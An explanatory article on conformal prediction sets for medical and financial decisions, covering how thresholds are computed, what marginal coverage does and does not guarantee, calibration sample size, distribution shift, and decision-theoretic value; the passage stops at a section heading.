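# Conformal prediction sets for high-stakes decisions and how people interpret them

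## How a conformal prediction set is built

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers. The user picks a rate, such as 90%, and the method builds the sets so that, averaged over many cases, they contain the true answer at least that often. It works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs on cases whose answers are known. If the question has a fixed list of answers, such as which disease a patient has, the result is a short list called a conformal prediction set. If the answer is a number, such as next month's return on a fund, the result is an interval.

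*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces conformal prediction to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999. In 2002, Vovk and Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, added the faster version that most people now use. Glenn Shafer coined the name in 2003 while writing a book on the subject with Vovk. Researchers have since promoted the method for medicine and finance, where a wrong answer can have serious consequences. The mathematics addresses whether a set contains the truth, but not whether it helps the person who has to act on it.

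### Why one answer with a confidence number can mislead

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a telehealth doctor who uses an image model's predictions to help judge patients' photographs of skin complaints. The doctor has to decide whether each patient should see a specialist straight away or a primary care physician first. If the model returns only its top answer, naevus (a common mole), with 55% confidence, the doctor doesn't know how the other 45% is divided among other diagnoses. If more than half of that 45% is assigned to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the sensible advice may change even though naevus is still the most likely diagnosis.

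The 55% may also be inaccurate. A calibrated probability matches how often the event happens, so a quarter of the photographs to which the model gives a 25% chance of melanoma should turn out to be melanoma. Neural networks do not automatically produce calibrated probabilities. The last step of a typical classifier, called softmax, rescales the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, as probabilities do, but the rescaling does not ensure that they match real frequencies.

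Confidence scores can be too high or too low, by widely varying amounts. Older image networks tended to be overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer ones were right more often than their confidence implied on ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs. This pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where the network's design mattered more than its generation. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives examples of both errors. BioMedCLIP had an average confidence of 79% on one set of chest X-rays but was right about 50% of the time, while MedCLIP had an average confidence of 50% on another set and was right 79% of the time.

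Asking a chatbot-style model how sure it is does not solve the problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun and Ben Abacha, 2026) tested three families of models that answer questions about medical images and found that overconfidence persisted in larger models and with more careful prompts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) comes closest to the telehealth doctor's situation. It asked three commercial models to diagnose 78 cases photographed by patients and rate their confidence from one to five. The ratings were too high relative to the models' agreement with dermatologists and had almost no relation to how hard the case was. The models were cheap or mid-priced, so stronger ones may do better.

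Temperature scaling, one way to improve calibration, divides a network's raw outputs by a single constant, fitted on labelled data, before the softmax step. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6 for one of the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested. On badly corrupted images, though, such methods could leave a network worse calibrated than before.

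Even an uncorrected confidence score can help show which cases are hard. *MedJev* (2026) presents a medical image model that was right on 62% of all its test cases and on 93% of the cases in the 14% it was most confident about. Conformal prediction uses the model's scores as a rough ranking of how well possible answers fit, then uses real cases to set the cutoff.

### The procedure, with nineteen cases

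The usual version is split conformal prediction, which needs labelled cases that the model did not train on, called calibration cases. Despite the name, these cases set a threshold for the sets and do not turn the model's numbers into calibrated probabilities.

1. Hold back *n* labelled cases from training.
2. For each of them, compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly an answer fits the case according to the model. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
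3. Choose an error rate α, the share of misses to accept. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label. The set consists of every label that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the telehealth service has 19 photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and their scores, from smallest to largest, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.48, 0.57, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.94. The score of 0.94 means the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of only 6%. With α = 0.10, the threshold's position is (19 + 1) × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.82. The prediction set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.18, because 1 minus that probability is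 at most 0.82.

For a new photograph, the model assigns 0.55 to naevus, 0.25 to melanoma, 0.15 to benign keratosis (a harmless growth) and 0.05 to basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer). The set is {naevus, melanoma}. For a second photograph, the model assigns 0.97 to naevus, and the set has only one label, which makes it a singleton. A set's size is the number of labels it contains, and in these examples the set is larger when the model is less certain.

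The set for the first photograph depends heavily on the error rate:

| Error rate α | Position of the threshold score | Threshold | Lowest probability admitted | Set for the first photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 16th | 0.57 | 0.43 | naevus |
| 0.10 | 18th | 0.82 | 0.18 | naevus, melanoma |
| 0.05 | 19th | 0.94 | 0.06 | naevus, melanoma, benign keratosis |
| 0.04 | 20th, which does not exist | none | 0 | every label |

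At α = 0.20, melanoma drops out of the set, though the photograph and the model are the same. In the last row, α is smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). Nineteen cases are too few to support a 96% coverage rate, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and includes every label.

The table also shows why the order of the model's probabilities matters more than their size. If the model halved every probability, the lowest admitted probability would halve too, and every set would stay the same.

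A set can also be empty. Suppose the model distinguishes seven skin conditions and, on a blurred photograph, gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12. None reaches the 0.18 threshold, so the set is empty. This is a by-product of the threshold, not evidence that the patient has none of the seven conditions. If the patient does have one of them, an empty set always leaves out the correct answer. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, explain that empty sets appear mostly when the classes are easy to separate and the required coverage is low, because the procedure can then leave some cases unlabelled and still reach that coverage. They suggest filling empty sets with an ordinary classifier's single best guess, or gradually lowering the probability cut-offs until every case has a label. The second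 method takes more work but can show that several labels are plausible.

### Why the sets reach the chosen rate

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, even though the cards are not independent.

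The new patient's true diagnosis has a score, although nobody yet knows which of the candidate scores it is. By step 4, the set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that score is at or below the threshold. So the chance of coverage is the chance that the true diagnosis's score does not exceed the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores.

When the new score is ranked together with the 19 calibration scores, exchangeability makes it equally likely to have each rank from 1 to 20. If its rank is 18 or less, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it falls under the threshold. If its rank is 19 or 20, it lies above the threshold. The chance of coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%. For general *n* and α, the chance is ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of the rounding up.

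The formula uses *n* + 1 because it counts the new case along with the *n* calibration cases. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth smallest score, which covers the new case 10 times in 11, or about 91%. The ninth smallest score would cover it only 9 times in 11, or about 82%, even though nine is 90% of ten.

Rounding up adds less than one rank out of *n* + 1, so if no two scores tie, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). With a 90% target, this limit is 95% for 19 calibration cases and 90.2% for 500. Ties can push coverage above this limit. A model that gave every label the same probability on every photograph would produce identical scores, so every set would contain every label and coverage would be 100%. Breaking ties at random restores the limit.

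Exchangeability is also the reason for holding cases back from training. A network usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores from the training cases would be too low, and so would the threshold. Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, uses all the cases for training. It adds the new case to the data with each candidate label in turn, refits the model each time, and keeps the labels whose scores are not unusually high compared with the others. Refitting a large neural network this many times usually takes far too much computation.

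The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of scores that are random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of labels, large enough to include the true label at the promised rate but otherwise useless. The guarantee is also an average over cases and over the draw of calibration cases, so it does not apply to each patient separately.

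The coverage target also doesn't determine how the sets divide between singletons and larger ones. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an example with two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, and a 90% target. One system returns a correct singleton for 80% of patients, a wrong singleton for 10% and both answers for 10%. Another returns both answers for 90% of patients and a wrong singleton for 10%. Both meet the target, but every singleton from the second system is wrong. Singletons are usually more accurate than this in practice. In the paper's experiment with HAM10K, a public collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories, singletons were correct at a rate above the overall target. That accuracy came from the network's ability to tell easy cases from hard ones, which the conformal procedure doesn't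 control.

In the same experiment, Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. Most of the sets contained both kinds, as the doctor's {naevus, melanoma} does.

### How the choice of score changes the sets

Any score gives the promised coverage, but the choice of score can make the sets better or worse. The score used so far, 1 minus the probability of the label, results in the same probability cut-off for every case. Sadinle and colleagues proved that, if the model's probabilities were exactly right, no other rule with the same overall coverage would produce smaller sets on average. But Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) argue in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that using one cut-off for every case often gives hard cases too little coverage. The blurred photograph, whose set was empty, is an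 example.

Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds labels from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold. If the model's probabilities were perfect, a threshold of 90% would do. For a real model, the threshold has to be set from calibration cases. Each case's score is the running total once the true label is added, and the threshold is the score at the same ranked position as before. Suppose it is 0.93. The photograph with 0.97 on naevus still gets a single label. The one with 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 now gets three, since the first two reach only 0.80. The blurred photograph gets all seven, since the first six reach only 0.88. This version always includes the label that takes the total past the threshold, so no set is empty.

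Adaptive sets can grow very long when there are many possible labels. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) measured this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With a standard network and a 90% target, the adaptive sets averaged 10.4 labels, and 552 of 20,000 images got more than 100. The sets grow this long because the model gives hundreds of labels tiny probabilities whose order is mostly chance. When the true labels of some calibration images rank among these, the threshold rises, and the sets for hard images then include many implausible labels.

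Their remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets, adds a penalty to the score of any label below a certain place in the list. If the penalty is 0.1 per place after the fifth, the seventh label's score rises by 0.2, so it needs a higher threshold to enter the set. The average size fell from 10.4 labels to 2.1 at the same coverage. But when the penalty was strong enough to limit every set to five labels, the largest sets, which went to hard images, contained the true label only 83% of the time. Slightly larger sets for easy images kept overall coverage the same. A light penalty kept coverage more even across set sizes.

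These sets are usually compared with a top-k list, which contains the model's *k* most likely labels, with the same *k* for every case. In the ImageNet test, lists of a fixed length needed 2.6 labels on average to reach 90% coverage. A top-k list offers alternatives, but its length does not show how doubtful the case is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) points out that users also cannot choose an error rate in advance, because they pick *k* and then measure how often the lists miss. For an experiment with human participants, the researchers fixed *k* at 3 on three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, emotions in online comments and types of names in sentences. They then tuned regularised conformal sets to the same error rate. These sets averaged 1.68, 2.49 and 1.82 labels, and their coverage was at most 2.6 percentage points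 below that of the lists. The experiment then tested whether people do better with the shorter sets.

A better model also produces smaller sets, and some of that improvement is possible without retraining. MIT's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* (2025) describes a method by Divya Shanmugam and colleagues that runs the model on several cropped, flipped or zoomed copies of each image and combines the predictions before the conformal step. The researchers use part of the held-back data to learn how best to combine the predictions. Their sets were 10 to 30% smaller on standard image benchmarks with the same guarantee, so the gain in accuracy outweighed the effect of having fewer calibration cases.

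For skin images, where the list of conditions is short, sets are often small to begin with. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), most test images from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions, got one or two labels at an 80% coverage target. Even a two-label set, such as {naevus, melanoma}, can fail to settle whether a lesion is cancerous.

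### Intervals for a number

The same method works for numerical predictions with a different score, the simplest being the absolute error, which is the distance between the prediction and the true value. Suppose a model forecasts a fund's monthly return, and we calculate its errors for 19 past months that were not used to fit it. If the 18th smallest error is 4.1 percentage points and the forecast for next month is 0.8%, the 90% interval runs from −3.3% to 4.9%. The rank argument still holds if the months are exchangeable, but data that arrive in time order often are not.

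This interval has the same width every month, in calm and turbulent markets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes two scores that let the width vary. The first divides each error by the estimated typical error for that kind of case. Suppose a model predicts a weekly drug dose of 35 mg for two patients, with a typical error of 5 mg for the first and 10 mg for the second, and the threshold on the divided errors is 1.6. The first patient's interval is 27 to 43 mg, and the second's is 19 to 51 mg.

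The second score starts from a model that already predicts a range, for example between the values below which the return should fall 5% and 95% of the time. The score is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of that range, and it is negative if the value lies inside. The method then moves both ends of every range outward by the threshold. If the model's range for next month is −2% to 3% and the threshold is 0.5 percentage points, the interval becomes −2.5% to 3.5%. If the model's ranges were too wide on the calibration cases, the threshold is negative and the intervals shrink. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this method, called conformalised quantile regression, because it estimates the ends of the range directly. An estimate of typical error, by contrast, may not scale correctly when the user asks for 99% coverage instead of 90%.

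## What the coverage guarantee promises and leaves open

The 90% in the examples so far comes from the inequality P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 0.1. X is what the model receives about a new case, such as a photograph, Y is the true answer, and C(X) is the prediction set. To interpret the probability P, we need to know which parts of the inequality vary by chance.

### What is random in the formula

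The new case's X, its true answer Y and the calibration cases all vary, while the model stays fixed. The calibration cases determine the threshold and therefore the sets. For the telehealth service with 19 calibration photographs, one trial consists of collecting 19 fresh labelled photographs, computing a threshold from them, drawing one new patient from the same population and checking whether that patient's set contains the correct diagnosis. If the service repeated this trial many thousands of times, at least 90% of the sets would contain the correct diagnosis.

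Real services instead calibrate once and then apply the same threshold to every patient who follows. The doctor sees these patients one at a time, each with a particular age, skin type and disease. So a reader can take "90%" to mean at least four different things.

| Reading | Formula | In the skin service | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal coverage | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | 90% of all sets contain the diagnosis | Exchangeable cases |
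| Group coverage | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X in group G) ≥ 1 − α | 90% of the sets for patients over 70 contain the diagnosis | Enough calibration cases in each group |
| Class coverage | P(Y ∈ C(X), given Y = y) ≥ 1 − α | 90% of the sets for people who have melanoma include melanoma | Enough calibration cases with each diagnosis |
| Individual coverage | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α | 90% of the sets for patients with exactly this photograph contain the diagnosis | Assumptions about the population |

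Ordinary split conformal prediction provides only marginal coverage, meaning coverage averaged over observations. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) distinguishes this from coverage for each observation and notes that the averaged condition is weaker.

Suppose the service sees 1,000 patients, 900 with routine complaints and 100 with rare ones. The sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the routine patients (855 people) and 45% of those with rare complaints (45 people). That makes 900 out of 1,000, exactly the promised 90%, but a patient with a rare complaint is more likely than not to get a set that leaves out their disease. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions about a blood pressure drug could be right for 95% of patients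 overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

This happens because all patients share one threshold. The model's errors are larger on hard cases, so the misses that the procedure allows in 10% of cases tend to be hard ones. Rare cases also contribute few calibration scores, so they have little influence on the threshold.

Real data show the same pattern. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, randomly split 4,601 labelled emails into training, calibration and test cases eight times and built sets with a target error rate of 5%. The sets missed 3.6% of the legitimate emails and 9.1% of the spam. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, using a 90% coverage target and 200 calibration cases. One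 of the paper's own methods, which gives larger sets to images where the model is less reliable, covered 91.2% of all images but only 74.5% of the least reliable group. The paper's averages imply that only about one in twenty images had low or middling reliability, too few to pull the overall figure below target.

If group coverage is poor for one age group, a doctor can treat sets for those patients with more caution, because their age is known. Poor class coverage is harder to guard against. If the 100 rare patients all have melanoma, the doctor would need to know the diagnosis to know that the set is unreliable.

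### Why no method covers every individual

A patient would want individual coverage, but Vovk proved that no method can guarantee it for every possible population and still produce useful sets. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved a closely related result. Vovk's theorem applies when no exact value of X has a positive chance of recurring, which is practically true of photographs. A method with this guarantee would then have to include each label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. With seven skin conditions and a 90% target, its sets would contain at least 6.3 labels on average. When the answer is a number, its interval would have to be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

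The proof compares two populations that are almost never distinguishable from a sample of labelled cases. In the first, a method omits melanoma from the set 30% of the time for some narrow range of similar photographs, because hardly anyone with such a photograph has melanoma. The second population is identical except that everyone in that range has melanoma. If only one patient in a million falls in the range, a sample of 1,000 cases will contain nobody from it at least 99.9% of the time. The method then receives the same data in both populations and returns the same sets. In the second population it therefore still omits melanoma about 30% of the time, so coverage in the range is about 70%. To guarantee 90% coverage there, the method must include melanoma at least 90% of the time in the first population too. The same argument works for every other label.

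A useless procedure reaches this limit exactly by ignoring the photograph and returning all seven labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. It gives every patient 90% coverage, and its sets average 6.3 labels.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would avoid the problem. The method would have to reach the target coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population, without anyone naming the subgroups beforehand, but not for every individual. A crude way to meet this requirement is to miss only αδ of all patients. Then even if every miss falls in one subgroup of size δ, that subgroup's error rate is α. To guarantee 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the service would run the ordinary procedure at 99%. The paper's main theorem is that no method can do essentially better, as measured by the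 average length of its intervals.

Both results concern methods that must work for any population. But *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) derives a bound on coverage for patients with particular measurements, using an assumption like "patients with similar measurements have similar outcomes." Such an assumption has to come from medical knowledge because, as the two-population argument shows, no sample of realistic size would reveal that it fails in a narrow range of measurements.

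### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

Coverage can be achieved for groups chosen in advance. The simplest method calibrates each group separately, so the threshold for patients over 70 comes only from calibration cases over 70. In the example of 1,000 patients, separate thresholds would cover about 90% of each group, or 810 routine patients and 90 rare ones, for the same total of 900. The routine patients' sets would get shorter and 45 more of them would miss the correct label, while the rare patients' sets would get longer and 45 fewer would miss it.

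When groups overlap, as women and people over 70 do, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group the patient belongs to and use the one that gives the largest prediction set. They also considered groups of similar patients, defined as everyone within some distance of the patient. This can work when similarity is based on a few measurements. When the number of measurements is more than about twice the number of cases, the family of possible groups is so flexible that the guarantee again requires prediction sets as large as the crude method's. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so comparing raw photographs would run into this limit with up to about 75,000 cases.

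Class coverage needs a different procedure because the service doesn't know the patient's class. The service computes one threshold from the calibration photographs of melanoma, another from those of naevi, and so on, then tests each candidate label against the threshold for that class. Suppose the model tends to assign melanoma too low a probability, and the melanoma threshold is 0.97. Melanoma then enters the set whenever the model assigns it a probability of at least 3%. Most true melanomas get a set that includes melanoma, but so do many harmless moles.

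In Vovk's email data, separate thresholds raised the share of sets with two labels only from 0.4% to 1.2%. The sets left out the correct label for 5.1% of legitimate emails and 5.2% of spam. The classifier was already right about 95% of the time, though, so there was little uncertainty to begin with. Separate thresholds also allow a different error rate for each class. Vovk points out that sending a real email to the spam folder does more harm than letting spam through. A dermatology service might likewise accept a 1% error rate for melanoma and 20% for benign keratosis.

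The larger drawback of guaranteeing coverage separately for each category is the amount of data required. A 1% error rate for melanoma requires at least 99 calibration photographs of melanoma. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes melanoma. Vovk recommends against letting any category become too small, "say, less than 100" cases. At 100 cases per category, eight groups would need 800 calibration cases, and dividing each group into seven diagnoses would raise the total to 5,600.

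A compromise is to aim for even coverage across a few quantities that summarise how hard a case is. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage* (2025, a paper on image classifiers) uses the model's confidence and a "trust score" that estimates how far the model departs from the best possible classifier. This generally improved coverage within classes and demographic groups on several image collections, but the method doesn't guarantee an improvement for each class or group.

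Because these methods exist, Jessica Hullman (2024) objects in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* to critics who dismiss all conformal prediction because its simplest version has only marginal coverage.

### The luck of the calibration draw

A service that calibrates only once may get a threshold that is too low or too high. Its actual coverage is the threshold's percentile among scores in the population, so a threshold at the 87th percentile covers 87% of future patients. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If no scores tie, the percentiles of the 99 scores are random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100%. The 90th smallest then follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Vovk published the equivalent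 formula in terms of the binomial distribution.

In general, if the threshold is the *k*th smallest of *n* scores, realised coverage follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. With a 90% target, this gives:

| Calibration cases | Distribution of realised coverage | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
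| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost none |

Mean coverage hardly changes down the table, which is why descriptions of the method often state that the guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases. Halving the spread takes about four times as many cases. With 19 photographs, the telehealth service has a 20% chance of coverage below 85% and an 8% chance of coverage below 80%.

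Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that it is misleading in medicine to say the guarantee holds for any calibration sample size, because labelled data are scarce and a hospital will rarely recalibrate. They trained a model on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, then calibrated it many times with separate small samples. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly what the Beta distribution predicts. Coverage this low disappeared only at 200 cases. They warn that a clinician who has read that the sample size doesn't matter could trust a calibration set that is far too small.

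The mathematics is not in dispute, and nobody appears to have published a reply. But Kladny and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that guarantees for a single calibration, such as Vovk's, become useful only with very large samples. By Vovk's formula, a service with 99 calibration cases that wants at least 90% coverage can set α to 0.05 instead of 0.10, and realised coverage will then be below 90% in only about 2.5% of calibrations. With 1,000 cases, aiming for 91.5% coverage gives 95% confidence that realised coverage will be at least 90%. Both adjustments make the prediction sets larger. With fewer than 29 cases, even using the largest score as the threshold gives less than 95% confidence in 90% coverage.

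*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes a guarantee of this stricter kind and compares it with the usual one at 100 and 1,000 calibration cases. The stricter version shifts the whole distribution of coverage upward so that a chosen share of calibrations give coverage above the required minimum.

Chance variation in the calibration sample also limits attempts to fix coverage group by group. A service that divides 1,000 cases among ten groups gets ten thresholds, each with a spread in coverage of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a single threshold. The problem is worse for methods that calibrate on the cases most similar to the patient, and it affects the size of the sets as well as their coverage. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) notes that because few cases effectively count, the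 output is highly sensitive to the particular calibration sample.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The coverage guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. Suppose the service's sets cover 95% of routine patients and 45% of rare ones, and it then opens in a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare complaints. Overall coverage there would be 70%, halfway between the two rates, even though the diseases, the model and the threshold are unchanged.

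Larger changes can push coverage far below the target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on test patients from the original data set, but from 21% to 25% on patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Because there were only two possible answers, about three quarters of the MIMIC-IV sets were either empty or contained only the wrong answer. The researchers chose the hospital data as a stress test, and coverage might fall less in a more typical move between hospitals.

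The 80% result on the original data has a different explanation, probably chance in a small test set. All five coverage figures on that data are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only about 61 patients. A shortfall of six patients in a group that size is not very surprising, especially since the random choice of calibration data also affects coverage. The researchers attribute the result to that model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the guarantee holds for any model, however poor its probabilities.

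Reweighting can restore coverage if someone knows how the population has changed. Suppose the service calibrated on 900 routine cases and 100 rare ones, and the specialist clinic has equal numbers of each. Each routine case then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rare case a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The service sorts the scores as before, but sets the threshold where the accumulated weight, rather than the number of cases, reaches 90% of the total. (The exact version also gives the new case a weight, just as the ordinary procedure adds one to *n*.) The rare cases, which are harder, now have much more influence, so the threshold rises and average coverage in the new clinic returns to 90%. Coverage among the rare patients improves, though it may still be well below 90%.

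Weighting the calibration cases unequally reduces the information they carry. The 1,000 cases here carry roughly as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. Weighting cannot help if the new clinic sees a kind of patient who does not appear in the calibration data.

Reweighting by patient type also assumes that the relation between photographs and diagnoses has stayed the same. If a disease becomes more common but looks the same, the service can weight by diagnosis instead. If pathologists change the criteria for melanoma, or a new disease appears that resembles a common rash, the old scores no longer describe the new cases and the service needs new labels. Hullman and colleagues write that weighting methods rely on additional knowledge about the shift, and Hullman stresses in a 2024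 article that no method avoids this need. Even the most flexible methods, from Isaac Gibbs and colleagues, require the user to choose in advance a family of shifts to protect against. For data that arrive in sequence, other methods adjust the threshold after each miss.

Coverage may survive a shift in the data by luck. A commenter on Hullman's article who works with health insurance claims expected Covid to ruin the coverage of intervals for patients' costs, but reported that it did not. When coverage does fail, the sets give no reliable warning. Hullman found medical papers that describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how strange a new patient is. The review *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* defines it partly as the extent to which a new data point differs from the existing data. But the usual score is one minus the probability the model gives a label. If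 the model gives 97% to naevus, the score for naevus is 0.03 and the set reassuringly contains only that label, however strange the photograph is.

### The claim that conformal sets are personalised

Medical papers often present conformal prediction as a way to measure uncertainty for each patient. The most prominent example is the *Nature Medicine* commentary *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023). It argues that models tuned for accuracy across a population can't answer a patient who asks "Are you sure?", and says conformal prediction provides "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In its example, a patient with a headache gets a list of possible causes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with, say, 95% confidence.

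Other papers treat a guarantee about the average as one about individual patients. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, the skin-lesion paper, correctly calls the guarantee marginal but then describes an uncertainty bound "for each individual". *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, on coronary artery disease, starts by saying that clinicians need to know how reliable a prediction is for a given patient, then gives the marginal formula. The title of *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* claims individualized uncertainty for multiple sclerosis, but the paper checks validity by comparing the chosen and observed error rates across the whole test set. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the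 example of a patient, John Smith, whose 95% set is {B, D}, and says that his disease is "either B or D with 95% probability".

The formula does not support that reading. The set for the blurred photograph in the previous section was empty, yet that reading would give it a 90% probability of containing the patient's diagnosis. The reading is also wrong for a set with every possible label, which is certain to contain the diagnosis. For John Smith, the true probability could be well above or below 95%, depending on how often patients like him turn out to have B or D. If he resembles the 100 rare patients in the earlier example, it could be less than half.

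Conformal prediction sets are partly personalized, since each set depends on the patient's own data and harder cases tend to get larger sets. *PersonalizedUS* (2024), a system for breast ultrasound, has a somewhat stronger case for being called personalized because it groups patients by their features and calibrates within each group. Its coverage approaches individual coverage but does not reach it.

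*Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) is more careful than the earlier *Nature Medicine* commentary, with which it shares four authors. It states that the sets are specific to each individual but the guarantee is "only marginal", and it lists guarantees for individuals among the field's unsolved problems. A public summary of the paper nevertheless opens with the prospect of "personalised assurance" for each prediction.

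One of Hullman's readers suggested that when a set contains both possible answers, the doctor can avoid the mistake by saying that this case can't be classified at the accuracy the service requires. Hullman agreed, provided that nobody takes this as the probability that the patient has the disease.

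## What a rational decision maker can do with a set

A doctor who understands what 90% coverage means still has to decide whether to refer the patient. Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald founded in the 1940s, can be used to calculate how much a prediction set could improve that decision if the doctor reasoned perfectly. This is the most that real people can gain from the set.

### Losses and the value of a signal

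Hullman and colleagues break a decision problem into states of the world, actions, a loss for each combination of action and state, and a signal, which is what the person sees before choosing. In the telehealth service, the state is the patient's diagnosis, and the doctor can either refer the patient to a specialist or send them home. The signal might be the photograph, the model's probabilities or a prediction set. Ordering another test can count as a third action with its own cost.

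Suppose the loss is 10 for referring a patient, whatever the diagnosis, 1,000 for sending home a patient with melanoma, and 0 for sending home a patient with a naevus. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios affect the choice. If melanoma has probability *p*, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so referral is better whenever *p* is above 1%.

The value of a signal is the expected loss it saves an ideal Bayesian, who knows how often each state accompanies each signal, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose 2% of the service's patients have melanoma and the rest have naevi. Without any signal, the ideal Bayesian refers everyone at a loss of 10 per patient, since sending everyone home would bring a loss of 20. Suppose a model then assigns a 0.1% chance of melanoma to four patients in five and a 9.6% chance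 to the fifth, and both figures are accurate. The Bayesian sends the first group home, at an expected loss of 1 per patient, and refers the second. The average loss falls to 2.8, so the model's probabilities are worth 7.2 per patient. A perfect diagnosis would be worth 9.8, because the service would then refer only the 2% with melanoma.

This measure can differ from a count of correct diagnoses. If a doctor refers a patient with a 9.6% chance of melanoma and the mole turns out to be harmless, the referral was still the right decision given the information available, but it would be counted as an incorrect diagnosis.

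### Why calibrated probabilities are enough

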